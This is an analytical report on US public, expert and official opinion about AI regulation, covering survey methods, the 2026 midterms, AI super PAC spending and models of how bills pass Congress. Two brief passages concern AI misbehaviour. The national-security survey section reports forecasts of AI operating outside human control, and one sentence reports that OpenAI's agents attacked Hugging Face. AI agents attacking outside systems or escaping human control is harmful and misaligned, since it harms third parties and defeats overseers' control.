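Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a better test because it breaks down answers about regulation by how often people use AI. In June and July, 71% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 63% of heavy users. That eight-point gap is within the margin of error of about nine points, based on 253 non-users and 483 heavy users. A seven-point gap in the same direction in February and March is weak confirmation, because most of the respondents were the same people.

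Heavy users weren't keener on deregulation either. Only 6% said the government had done too much, compared with 13% of non-users, and 29% said it had done about the right amount, compared with 15% of non-users.

Views on whether the government has done enough about AI seem to depend more on enthusiasm for AI than on use of it. In the spring survey, 43% of those who expected AI to have a very positive impact still said the government had done too little, compared with 65% of all respondents, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. However, only about 90 respondents expected a very positive impact.

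Knowledge of AI, unlike use of it, is associated with slightly more support for regulation. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who answered three factual questions about AI correctly were about a quarter of a point more supportive of regulation on a seven-point scale, after adjusting for education, age and other differences. Frequent users don't necessarily know more about AI. Rutgers found that 82% of daily users said they understood the basics, but they scored 49% on a test of 12 statements, compared with 48% for all respondents.

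None of these comparisons shows how using AI affects a person's views, because people who distrust AI may avoid it. But if using AI sharply reduced demand for regulation, that demand should have fallen as more people used it. The share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in summer 2026, and Navigator's polls found growing demand for regulation during 2026.

### Expert samples

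Expert surveys can have the same wording faults. MITRE put its consumer-protection statement to "tech experts" too, and the 2023 survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI asked specialists to agree or disagree with fifty statements.

Pollsters can't weight an expert sample to correct for non-response, but they can estimate how much it might change the result. In the AI Impacts survey of 2023, 15% of the researchers invited took part, and about 35% of the respondents wanted slower AI progress. If researchers who wanted slower progress were twice as likely to reply as the rest, the true share among those invited was about 21%. If they were half as likely, it was about 52%. The result is therefore consistent with either a small minority or a narrow majority of the invited researchers wanting slower progress.

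A lopsided result can hold even under the worst assumptions about the people who didn't reply. The Centre for the Governance of AI invited 92 specialists to take its survey, and about 50 agreed that leading companies should assess risks before deployment. Even if all 41 who didn't reply had disagreed, 54% of those invited would still have been in favour.

Long surveys add another kind of self-selection. The few experts who finished Karger and colleagues' eight-hour questionnaire may be unusually interested in forecasting or have more free time than other experts.

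Respondents' employers also make survey results harder to interpret. Someone at an AI company may oppose a rule because it would cost the company money, or because they know from daily work that it wouldn't achieve anything, and their survey answer doesn't show which. They might also support a rule that would hurt a rival more than their own company. Organisers can at least report company staff separately, but those groups are very small. Karger and colleagues had 27 people from AI companies, so one person changing their mind would move the result by almost four percentage points, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 19 points. Reducing the margin to ten points would take about 96 people, nearly twice as many as their company staff and policy professionals combined.

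### Which claims survive

The claim that most Americans want more AI regulation than they have now holds up in every available test. In a March and April 2026 poll that offered a full range of answers, YouGov (2026) found that 48% wanted AI to be much more regulated, 27% somewhat more, 9% no change and 4% less, while 11% were unsure. The claim also holds when people can choose minimal regulation instead, when more regulation means risking falling behind China, and among heavy users of AI.

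Support for regulation also lasts for at least a few months. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%, which could be chance, while opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points. A steady total can hide people switching in both directions, and the center didn't publish how consistently individuals answered the regulation question. But the same people changed their minds about data centres, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers.

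People who say they want more AI regulation mean more than they think exists already. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a German survey from 2023 and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people considered the EU's planned rules adequate. If Congress passed a well-publicised law, the share of Americans wanting more regulation could fall a long way without anyone's underlying preference changing.

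Support for government tests and audits of AI that makes decisions about people is also solid, since it has stayed above 70% for two years and held up against the opposing arguments. Majority support for a pause, or for government approval of frontier models, hasn't been checked in a comparable way, so it may be less durable.

Polls provide much weaker evidence about who should regulate AI. In the spring, only 1% of Annenberg Public Policy Center respondents were unsure whether the government had done enough, but 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. Politicians who cite public opinion for one side of the preemption fight are therefore often relying on people who have no opinion on it. We also can't learn much from differences of a few points in support between measures.

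Near-unanimous expert support for risk assessments and audits deserves some confidence. The November 2026 finding that more than half of AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development needs much more caution, because the majority is narrow and a modest difference in who replied could have reversed it.

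## How public opinion reaches legislators

Most Americans have wanted more AI regulation for years, but Congress has passed very little. Public opinion affects a bill only if legislators know what voters want and have a reason to act on it. That reason is usually fear of losing an election, so the number of people who would change their vote over AI matters as much as the number who favour a rule.

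A senator might vote against compulsory audits of AI companies even if 70% of constituents favour them. The senator might wrongly believe that most constituents oppose audits, or might know the true figure but expect nobody to base their vote on the issue. Party leaders might have made opposition to audits a test of loyalty, or a rich donor might be threatening to fund a primary challenger. Any one of these could be enough for a no vote, without any drop in public support.

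### How often majorities get what they want

Political scientists disagree about how much influence ordinary voters have. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed national policy changes. For each proposal, they estimated support among middle-income people and among people richer than 90% of the population, scored the positions of 43 interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

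Support among middle-income people predicted policy fairly well on its own. When Gilens and Page also accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups, its estimated effect fell to 0.03. The estimates were 0.76 for affluent people and 0.56 for interest groups, with each measure scaled from 0 to 1. Journalists reported this as proof that the United States is an oligarchy.

Critics answered that middle-income and affluent people mostly want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes the government is following. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. The affluent got their way on 53% of those and the middle on 47%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) used simulated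 data to show that the original method tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens. Gilens and Page replied that people who win only when the rich agree with them don't have much influence of their own.

Another of their results may matter more for AI, and the dispute doesn't affect it. Even when 80% of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. This bias towards doing nothing makes audits and approval regimes less likely despite public support, because they would need new laws. It also makes preemption less likely, which suits most people because they want Congress to leave state laws alone.

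State governments don't do much better. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips 2012) estimated opinion in each state on 39 policies and found that state policy matched the majority view only about half the time, roughly as often as it would by chance. Yet a state was much more likely to have a policy if the policy was popular there. Both could be true if, say, most states adopted a policy only once support passed 65%. Opinion would then make a big difference, but majorities of 55% or 60% would still lose. Policy matched opinion more often on issues that got more public attention.

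Majority support can go unmet for decades, though campaigners sometimes treat the delay as temporary. The Center for AI Policy's *When Polling Is Ahead of Politicians* (2024) lists marijuana legalisation, term limits and universal health insurance as ideas that had majority support years before politicians took them up. These examples are less encouraging than the group intended, because Americans have favoured term limits for Congress for decades and still have neither those nor universal health insurance. Many states did legalise marijuana, but often because voters bypassed their legislators with a ballot measure.

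### Whether legislators know what voters want

Legislators can badly misjudge their constituents' opinions. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), Broockman and Skovron surveyed 3,765 state-level politicians in 2012 and 2014 about opinion in their districts on nine issues, and compared the answers with estimates from large polls. Politicians in both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were. Republican politicians made larger errors, which exceeded 20 percentage points on some questions. One likely cause is that Republican citizens contacted legislators more often in those years, so politicians heard from an unrepresentative group.

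Congressional staff make similar mistakes. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019) asked 101 senior aides what their constituents thought of five policies, including background checks for gun buyers and a higher minimum wage. Aides who relied more on conservative and business groups for information misjudged constituents' views more, and aides tended to assume that constituents agreed with them. The sample is small and few of those invited took part, but the result fits what Broockman and Skovron found among politicians.

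Telling legislators what their constituents think only sometimes has an effect. In a New Mexico field experiment, Butler and Nickerson sent randomly chosen state legislators the results of a poll in their own districts on a spending proposal (*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, 2011). Those legislators were more likely than the others to vote with their districts. But when Kalla and Porter (2020) offered 2,346 legislators a free online summary of their constituents' views, only 11% looked at it, and they were no more accurate about those views afterwards. The New Mexico letters were probably more interesting to legislators because they concerned an upcoming vote.

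No comparable study of AI seems to exist. The congressional aides who favoured a mixture of federal and state rules were giving their own opinions, not estimating what voters think. Legislators could misjudge public opinion on AI in either direction. One who hears mainly from AI companies may underestimate the demand for rules, while one whose office has spent a month answering calls about a data centre may overestimate how much voters care about the issue.

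### What officials think about AI

Officials also act on their own opinions. For *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 local elected officials in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 a year later, after it.

| Local officials' view | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI should be regulated (all) | 56% | 74% |
| AI should be regulated (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
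| AI should be regulated (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

Support for regulation among Republican officials rose by 25 points in a year. Hardly any politician had yet lost an election over AI, so fear of voters is an unlikely explanation. The officials were probably reacting to the same news about chatbots as everyone else. Politicians and the public can change their views in the same direction without influencing each other, so agreement between them is weak evidence that politicians respond to public opinion.

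Of the local officials, 76% thought retraining would be beneficial and 58% rejected a universal basic income. They were more opposed to basic income than the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed. Most (57%) thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make any. But by 2026, dozens of local governments had voted on data-centre moratoriums.

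The evidence on state legislators is older and thinner. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff describe a survey they emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. Only 129 offices answered, about 2%. Of these, 96% wanted careful management of AI, and 65% thought it better to start regulating immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Support was lower for a specific rule, with only 45% favoring compulsory risk assessments for certain AI products.

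National security practitioners are the most recently surveyed group. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 people, who answered more than 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had worked in the US government or still did, for a median of ten years. The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI will be operating outside human control within ten years, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. In announcing the survey, the Institute for Security and Technology wrongly described 33% as the share of respondents who expected this to happen.

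Among the 42 respondents who answered the cybersecurity questions, 93% favoured mandatory rules to reduce AI's cyber risks. The institute observes that this anonymously expressed consensus has led to few public calls for regulation. Serving officials usually can't campaign for a law, and former ones may have clients to consider. Several respondents also complained that policymakers depend on industry for technical advice because they can't evaluate AI systems themselves. The same dependence was associated with distorted impressions among congressional aides.

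The survey closed just before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so respondents might be more alarmed today. But most of them are current or former policy advisers, and few will ever vote on a bill.

### How AI becomes a party issue

Republicans and Democrats who are equally worried about AI may still want different laws. In the survey of state legislators, 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans preferred formal government regulation. Most Republicans wanted something softer. The sample had only about 43 Democrats, so the 29-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 17 points, even if the respondents were typical of their parties.

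Jacobson and colleagues also followed AI bills through three state legislatures to see what made members vote with their parties. In 2019, Idaho legislators considered a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial. Its supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased. Some legislators objected that there was no such problem, so the sponsor dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias but kept a rule giving the public access to information about how it works. The bill then passed unanimously.

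In Illinois, a 2019 bill that made employers tell applicants when AI was reviewing their video interviews passed with support from both parties. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment requiring certain employers to report applicants' race. Colorado's 2021 bill on insurance pricing set insurers against civil-rights groups and passed on a party-line vote, but a bill restricting facial recognition passed there the next year with Republican support. Six academics backed the facial recognition bill, and only two witnesses opposed it.

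All of these measures became law, so they can't show how often partisan conflict defeats a bill. They do show that legislators can split along party lines in committee even when voters from both parties agree in polls.

### How much voters cared in 2026

The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first general election in which political groups spent heavily on AI. Whether the spending threatened any legislator depends largely on how important AI was to voters, and pollsters got very different results depending on how they measured this. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collects the pre-election figures, and *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) gives the figure from NBC's exit poll.

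| Poll | What voters said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October | AI or data centres are the most important issue for my vote | under 0.5% |
| New York Times/Siena, battleground states, October | The same | under 1% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | AI is the most important problem facing the country | 3% |
| NBC exit poll, November | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in my vote | 56% |

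Voters can name only one most important issue, but they can call prices, immigration, health care and AI all major factors, so the 56% doesn't show that AI swung half the electorate. Knox (2026) reports in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* that voters in the same exit poll were most concerned with economics. In the New York Times/Siena poll, 22% named the economy as their most important issue, and AI tied for 19th place.

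AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) reports that, in eight states with competitive Senate races, 81% of likely voters preferred guardrails on AI and 6% preferred no regulation. But a senator could safely ignore this preference if nearly all of the voters who held it were going to vote based on other issues, such as food prices.

Each voter who switches from the incumbent to the challenger moves the margin by two votes, because the incumbent loses one and the challenger gains one. If 0.5% of voters switched over AI, the margin would move by one percentage point, which matters only in an extremely close race. This is an upper limit, because many of the people who named AI would have voted for the challenger anyway. If 3% switched, the margin would move by six points, enough to decide many more races, but Reuters/Ipsos asked respondents about the country's problems, not how they would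 vote.

Campaign professionals evidently thought AI was worth mentioning. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis that found Democrats running advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and governors' races. Technology and AI was the sixth-biggest topic in Democratic advertising by spending. Hashim and colleagues think AI mainly fed into wider worries about corruption, jobs and electricity bills. Someone who blames a data centre for a high electricity bill may well tell a pollster that their main issue is the cost of living, so "most important issue" questions probably understate AI's influence somewhat.

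Brad Carson, who leads the safety group Public First, argues that politics is about assembling small numbers of intense voters. Guns and abortion have worked this way for years, even though neither is a top-five issue for most people. But voters focused on guns and abortion have organisations, voting guides and long memories, and it isn't yet clear that people worried about AI will still be voting on it in 2028.

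### What the campaign money bought

Money can make legislators nervous about an issue few voters care about. Leading the Future, which opposes most AI regulation, is a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and other technology donors, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, the campaign then went badly. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected, and the group reported no new donations in the third quarter.

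By mid-October Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million, including $8.2 million to oppose one candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so the spending did not make Congress more lenient through that seat. It may still have served as a warning to state legislators considering similar bills, who now know how much the industry might spend in response.

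Groups that favour regulation eventually outspent the industry side, by $44.4 million to $27.9 million as of 6 November, according to Gage. These totals are approximate, because Hashim and Irwin's October figure for Leading the Future alone is higher than Gage's later figure for the whole industry side. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, so much of the money for regulation also came from a frontier AI company.

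The two main networks had strikingly similar records in the races that Gage describes:

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (against most regulation) | Jared Moskowitz won in Florida | Lost all three competitive races |
| Public First (for regulation) | All four won | One won and four lost |

The table omits Leading the Future's wins in safe seats. A candidate's party predicted the result much better than the source of the money did. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat backed by the industry network beat the Republican backed by the safety network. If voters had chosen mainly on AI, the Republicans Public First backed should have done better.

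Public First nonetheless called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The industry got little for its money, but safety groups would have found it much harder to claim victory in a good Republican year.

Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance campaigned against candidates they considered too close to the AI industry, and every candidate they targeted lost. Gage counts 11 defeats, but both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the total is ten people, nine of them Republicans. If the Democratic wave alone gave each Republican an 80% chance of losing and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 13% of the time (0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13). The real probability would be higher because a wave affects every race at once. The record is therefore only weak evidence that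 the campaigns changed anything. A Democratic wave can't explain the defeat of the tenth target, Jimmy Gomez of California, because he was a Democrat, but a single race is also weak evidence.

### Whether AI decided any races

Anger over data centres helped fuel the Democrats' victory in the 2026 midterms, according to Chow (2026) in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victory at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Both accounts fit the results in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown called Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him, and in Texas, where Gina Hinojosa promised an immediate moratorium on new data centres and unseated Governor Greg Abbott.

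Voters in both states had other reasons to abandon Republicans. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises a column by the technology journalist Casey Newton, who lists high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption before AI. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, many presumably in places with no dispute over a data centre. Hashim concluded that AI didn't decide most people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures.

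The local ballot measures are the clearest evidence of what voters wanted, because voters could decide on data centres without weighing them against issues like inflation. They opposed data centres in 40 of 41 measures. These places weren't typical, since measures usually get on the ballot where people are already angry, but the result is still hard to dismiss. Ballot measures also turn opinion into law without going through legislators. There is no national equivalent that could be used to require audits of frontier models.

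### Why stronger bills became more likely

The election improved the prospects of strong AI bills, even where people voted Democratic for unrelated reasons such as petrol prices. Democrats took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). They had 47 before, so they would have at least 54 if they lost none of their own, and Hashim thought the morning after the election that they might reach 56. With 54 to 56 seats, they would need four to six Republican votes to end a filibuster, instead of 13.

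If a bill passes in 2027, that won't prove that public opinion on AI caused it. Better evidence would come from comparing similar districts to see whether Republicans lost more support where a data centre was in dispute. Researchers could also look for Republicans who opposed audits before the election, narrowly kept their seats and then voted for audits. Even those members might be responding to the summer's AI incidents, which alarmed both legislators and voters.

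Legislators' beliefs about why candidates lost could matter more than the actual reasons. If Republicans decide that they lost Ohio because of data centres, they will be more careful about AI, even if the actual reason for Husted's loss was prices. Hashim similarly expects members of Congress to be less afraid of industry super PACs after seeing them lose, although the candidates' party could explain most of those losses.

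Public demand for AI rules may not lead to legislation. Newton compares the present demand with the argument over social media after 2016, when years of public anger never led Congress to pass meaningful regulation and the job fell mostly to judges and juries. Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that any AI bill also has to survive President Trump's veto. Because the Constitution bars Trump from being elected again, voters can threaten only his party's chances in 2028, which he may or may not care about.

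## Why low expert support and high expected passage can coexist

AI specialists are too few to swing an election, and no bill needs their approval to become law. Most of a panel can therefore oppose a measure and still expect Congress to pass it. Even for one person, predicting what Congress will do is separate from judging what it should do. In LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, a legal specialist judged that a moratorium on state AI laws probably wouldn't get into the defence bill, and separately argued that Congress should preempt narrow categories of state law gradually over several years.

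People often confuse two versions of the claim that low expert support and high expected passage can coexist. In the strong version, most specialists in a named group oppose a measure, and its chance of passing by a stated date is above 50%. In the weak version, specialists like one measure less than another but think it is more likely to pass, even if both are unlikely to. Only the strong version justifies saying that experts "expect" an unpopular measure to pass.

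### Evidence for the weak version

The full paper by Karger and colleagues supports the weak version. Participants estimated the chance that the United States would implement each of six economic policies, or a similar one, by the end of 2026. Each cell below gives the share of a group that supported the policy, then the group's median estimate of that chance.

| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
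|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 71.8% / 10% | 69.2% / 11.3% | 76.3% / 3.5% | 78.5% / 20% |
| Modernised unemployment insurance | 62.3% / 10% | 55.8% / 10% | 63.2% / 1% | 64% / 15% |
| Manhattan Project for AI | 55.8% / 15% | 34.6% / 20% | 21.1% / 5% | 44.6% / 23% |
| Universal basic income | 37.4% / 0.4% | 34.6% / 1.8% | 39.5% / 0.1% | 47.9% / 5% |
| Compute tax | 30.5% / 6.6% | 42.3% / 9.5% | 44.7% / 1% | 55.2% / 15% |
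| Job guarantee | 13.7% / 0.8% | 34.6% / 3.5% | 28.9% / 0% | 57.1% / 10% |

All four groups thought the Manhattan Project for AI was the most likely of the six measures to pass. Yet it had the least support among superforecasters and the public, and tied for the least among AI experts. Economists were the only group in which a majority supported it.

Support was still some guide to expected passage. Excluding the Manhattan Project, the superforecasters' support ranks the other five policies in the same order as the probabilities they gave for passage, apart from one tie. The samples are also small. Eight of the 38 superforecasters supported the Manhattan Project, and three more would have brought it level with the job guarantee.

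The superforecasters gave the policy they considered most likely only a 5% chance, so a headline such as "Forecasters expect the AI policy they like least" would be badly misleading. There seems to be no comparable survey evidence in AI policy for the strong version of the claim, that experts expect a policy they oppose to pass.

### A model of passage

Written out, the product of a bill's chances at each stage is

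P(law) = P(agenda) × P(House | agenda) × P(Senate | agenda, House) × P(signed | agenda, House, Senate),

where the bar means "given that" and "signed" includes an override of a veto. Reaching the agenda here means getting into a text that leaders bring to a vote.

Suppose Congress is considering two measures. One would shield AI developers from most lawsuits, and its backers want to add it to the annual defence bill. The other would make developers pay for independent audits, but it has to pass as a separate bill under a president who dislikes it.

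| | Liability shield, in the defence bill | Compulsory audits, separate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Public support | 25% | 75% |
| Expert support | 15% | 80% |
| Reaches the agenda | 45% | 60% |
| House passes it | 95% | 80% |
| Senate passes it | 95% | 40% |
| President signs, or Congress overrides | 97% | 15% |
| **Becomes law** | **39%** | **3%** |

The unpopular shield is about 14 times as likely to become law as the popular audits, but it still isn't likely to pass. Its chance would reach 50% only if negotiators were at least 57% likely to put it in the defence bill and keep it there.

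Neither expert nor public support is a factor in the multiplication. If expert support for the shield fell from 15% to zero, its chance of passing would stay at 39% unless the new opponents persuaded somebody who could affect one of the stages. Suppose they testify and make the negotiators nervous enough that the chance of inclusion falls from 45% to 30%. The shield's overall chance then drops to 26%. If the same testimony only impresses senators who already opposed the shield, the overall chance stays at 39%. Public support also changes the chance of passing only by influencing people who can affect a stage.

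A bill's chance at each stage also depends on its having passed the earlier ones. A president might sign only 15% of the audit bills that legislators could plausibly write. But a bill with 60 votes in the Senate has some support in the president's party, which makes a signature more likely. If the chance of a signature at that stage is 40%, the audits have an 8% chance of becoming law instead of 3%. Forecasters who treat the stages as independent will usually be too pessimistic about bills that need both parties.

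The 45% for the shield may be too high. The nearest real example is federal preemption, which had failed to pass twice by December 2025, according to Transformer. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for short records, estimates the chance of success on the next attempt as (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2), which gives 1/4 here. Using 1/4 as the chance of inclusion lowers the shield's chance to 22%.

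### Who has to agree

In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines veto players as the people or bodies who must agree before a policy can change. In the United States these are the House, the Senate and, barring an override, the president. The theory predicts that change gets harder as the number of veto players grows or their views move further apart.

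A scale from 0 (no federal AI rules) to 10 (very strict ones) shows why. Suppose the House's ideal is 6, the Senate's is 5 and the president's is 1, and each accepts any law closer to its ideal than the present 0. The House would accept any law above 0, and the Senate would accept any of those below 10. The president would accept only laws between 0 and 2, so only those could pass without a veto override.

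Suppose most AI specialists want a 7, and the only bill on offer is a 1.5 that also overrides state laws. Many of them might think that bill is worse than no bill. They could still be right that it is the law most likely to pass, because it is the only kind that everyone with a veto would accept.

The Senate makes no difference in this example, because any law that suits both the president at 1 and the House at 6 will also suit a Senate at 5. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". A campaign that moved the Senate from 5 to 7 would not change the range of possible laws, while moving the president from 1 to 3 would triple it.

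Politicians can also look for a route with fewer veto players. When President Mitterrand of France refused to sign the right-wing government's ordinances, its majority in parliament passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he couldn't veto. American governors and presidents do something similar with executive orders, though a successor can reverse an order more easily than a law.

Different majorities can form within a real chamber, which the simple version of the model treats as a single point on a scale. Tsebelis therefore allows for small changes even where that version predicts none. He gives this as an explanation of why Bill Clinton's ambitious healthcare plan failed but smaller reforms later passed.

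In Keith Krehbiel's theory of "pivotal politics", the deciding vote usually belongs to the legislator needed to end a filibuster or override a veto, not the one who completes a simple majority. *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock* (Krehbiel 1996) argues that gridlock is a predictable result of these supermajority rules, whether or not one party controls both Congress and the presidency.

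If Democrats unite behind a bill next year, the senator who decides whether it overcomes a filibuster will probably be the fourth to sixth most sympathetic Republican. Overriding a veto would require winning over the eleventh to thirteenth, as well as 290 votes in a full House. At this stage, AI researchers' opinions matter if those Republicans listen to them. Public opinion in the senators' own states matters too, and a national figure of 70% may be a poor guide to it.

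The pivotal Republicans could support quite different laws. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation describes two possible bipartisan alliances in Congress. Progressive Democrats and populist Republicans could join to curb big technology companies and limit the pace of AI development, or pragmatists in both parties could join to speed up adoption. Either alliance would need 60 votes but not the agreement of most AI experts.

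### Windows for a new law

Attention to a problem comes and goes, so a measure's chances depend partly on which proposals are ready when attention arrives. The political scientist John Kingdon distinguished three "streams": the problems people are worried about, the proposals specialists and officials have been working on, and politics, meaning elections, public mood and who holds office. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe his "policy window" as an often fleeting opportunity to bring the three together, and most windows close before anyone uses them.

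This theory gives experts a role, since many work on proposals. It also explains how a proposal they dislike can win. After an accident, legislators want to vote for something within weeks, and a mediocre bill with finished text has an advantage over a better idea that still needs a year of drafting. Nobody could test Speaker Johnson's conditional offer to recall the House in September, because there was no agreed text. The White House had its voluntary accord signed within weeks.

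Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats getting an idea onto the agenda and getting it adopted as separate problems, and the audit example shows why. Suppose the audits normally have a 10% chance of reaching the agenda, and a disaster raises this to the 60% in the table. Their chance of becoming law rises from about 0.5% to 3%. They will still almost certainly fail, because the president is just as likely to veto them. The disaster makes a law likely only if it also changes the president's mind or a lot of Republican votes.

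Some participants in the survey by Karger and colleagues thought the government was unlikely to act soon because AI hadn't yet caused enough disruption, and some expected very rapid AI progress to make policies such as basic income inevitable. An economist with these views could oppose basic income but give it a 0.4% chance of passing by the end of 2026 and a high chance by 2040.

### Business influence when few voters are watching

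Companies have the most influence over rules that get little public attention. Culpepper's *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010) sums up his research on corporate takeover rules as "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Few voters know how takeover law works, so politicians leave the details to people who do, many of whom work for the companies affected. Culpepper calls this "quiet politics".

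Quiet politics could help an AI measure pass even if both the public and independent experts would reject it if they noticed it. For example, a definition on page 200 of a bill might exempt most models from audits, and no pollster would ask about it. Surveys therefore tend to miss the measures for which this theory makes its strongest prediction.

The theory works less well for prominent measures. According to American Affairs, Mark Smith examined more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce had taken a position and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. One reason is that the issues that unite businesses are often ones that voters notice. In late 2025, for example, the Chamber backed a ban on state AI laws, but most voters opposed it and it failed.

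Business can still win when an issue gets public attention. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, notes that united Swiss companies lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay but won one on inheritance tax, after persuading the press that the tax would kill small and medium-sized firms. Divided companies are in a weaker position. After the financial crisis, once it was clear that the British government would impose structural reforms on large banks, the banks abandoned their common front and each fought for its own interests. American AI companies were already divided in the 2026 campaign, when Anthropic and OpenAI's president funded opposite sides.

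### Public demand or organised interests

A measure can have low expert support and high expected passage in two very different situations. Voters may want it and get it even though experts think it is a mistake, or a well-organised group may get it passed even though neither voters nor experts want it. A survey of experts alone doesn't show which is happening. The difference matters because someone who sees the first as democracy working properly may see the second as a scandal.

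Public demand for data-centre moratoriums appears to be prevailing over specialist opinion, although nobody seems to have surveyed the specialists. Organised interests pushed for the bare moratorium on state AI laws against public opinion, and so far they have failed.

News coverage should have opposite effects in the two situations. A week of local television stories about a data centre makes a moratorium more likely, while a week of stories about a liability shield in the defence bill makes the shield less likely. Researchers could work out which force is behind a measure by checking whether its prospects rise or fall as coverage increases.

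Forecasts for the six economic policies offer rough evidence that public demand does not easily prevail over expert opposition. The job guarantee divided the public and economists most, and economists gave it a 0.8% chance of passing. Even the public gave it only 10%. Every group thought the Manhattan Project was more likely to pass, although it had less public support. That may be because it had obvious beneficiaries, including companies that would receive federal money and faster permits, or because participants thought a race with China would appeal to Congress.

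### Economists and average Americans

Disagreements between experts and the public are easiest to measure for economists. *Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) compared the answers of a University of Chicago panel of 41 leading economists with surveys of about 1,000 households each. Across 19 policy statements, the share who agreed differed between the two groups by an average of 35 percentage points. The economists were more left-leaning than the public and trusted markets more, but comparing only Democrats with similar trust in markets still left a gap of 30 points.

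Five of the statements concern policies for which it is easy to check what happened. The last column below describes federal policy when the surveys ended in 2012.

| Statement | Economists agreeing | Public agreeing | Federal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than car standards | 93% | 23% | Car standards, no carbon tax |
| "Buy American" rules help manufacturing employment | 11% | 76% | Buy American rules in force |
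| Ending mortgage tax deductions would make people's financial decisions more efficient | 89% | 36% | Deduction kept |
| The NAFTA trade agreement left Americans better off on average | 95% | 46% | NAFTA in force |
| The benefits of the 2008 bank bailouts outweighed the costs | 70% | 39% | Bailouts enacted |

Policy matched public opinion in the first three cases and economists' opinion in the other two. Economists evidently didn't get a carbon tax despite being nearly unanimous, but they weren't powerless either. Five statements are too few to show which outcome is more common, and a policy can match a group's opinion for reasons unrelated to that group. For example, homeowners and estate agents would have defended the mortgage deduction whatever the average American thought about efficiency.

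Telling people what economists think did little to move them toward the economists' view. When interviewers said that nearly all economic experts preferred a carbon tax, support for one rose from 23% to 26%. After people heard the experts' view, agreement that NAFTA had been beneficial rose from 46% to 51%, but agreement that stock prices are hard to predict fell from 55% to 42%. A legislator who votes against an expert consensus therefore needn't worry much that publicizing the consensus will change voters' minds.

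Sapienza and Zingales think the public distrusts assumptions that economists take for granted. Seventy percent of respondents knew that car standards would make cars more expensive. But only 17% of those who preferred standards to a petrol tax said they would switch if the government promised to offset the tax with other tax cuts. Among those who refused, 51% didn't trust the government to return the money and 14% didn't trust experts.

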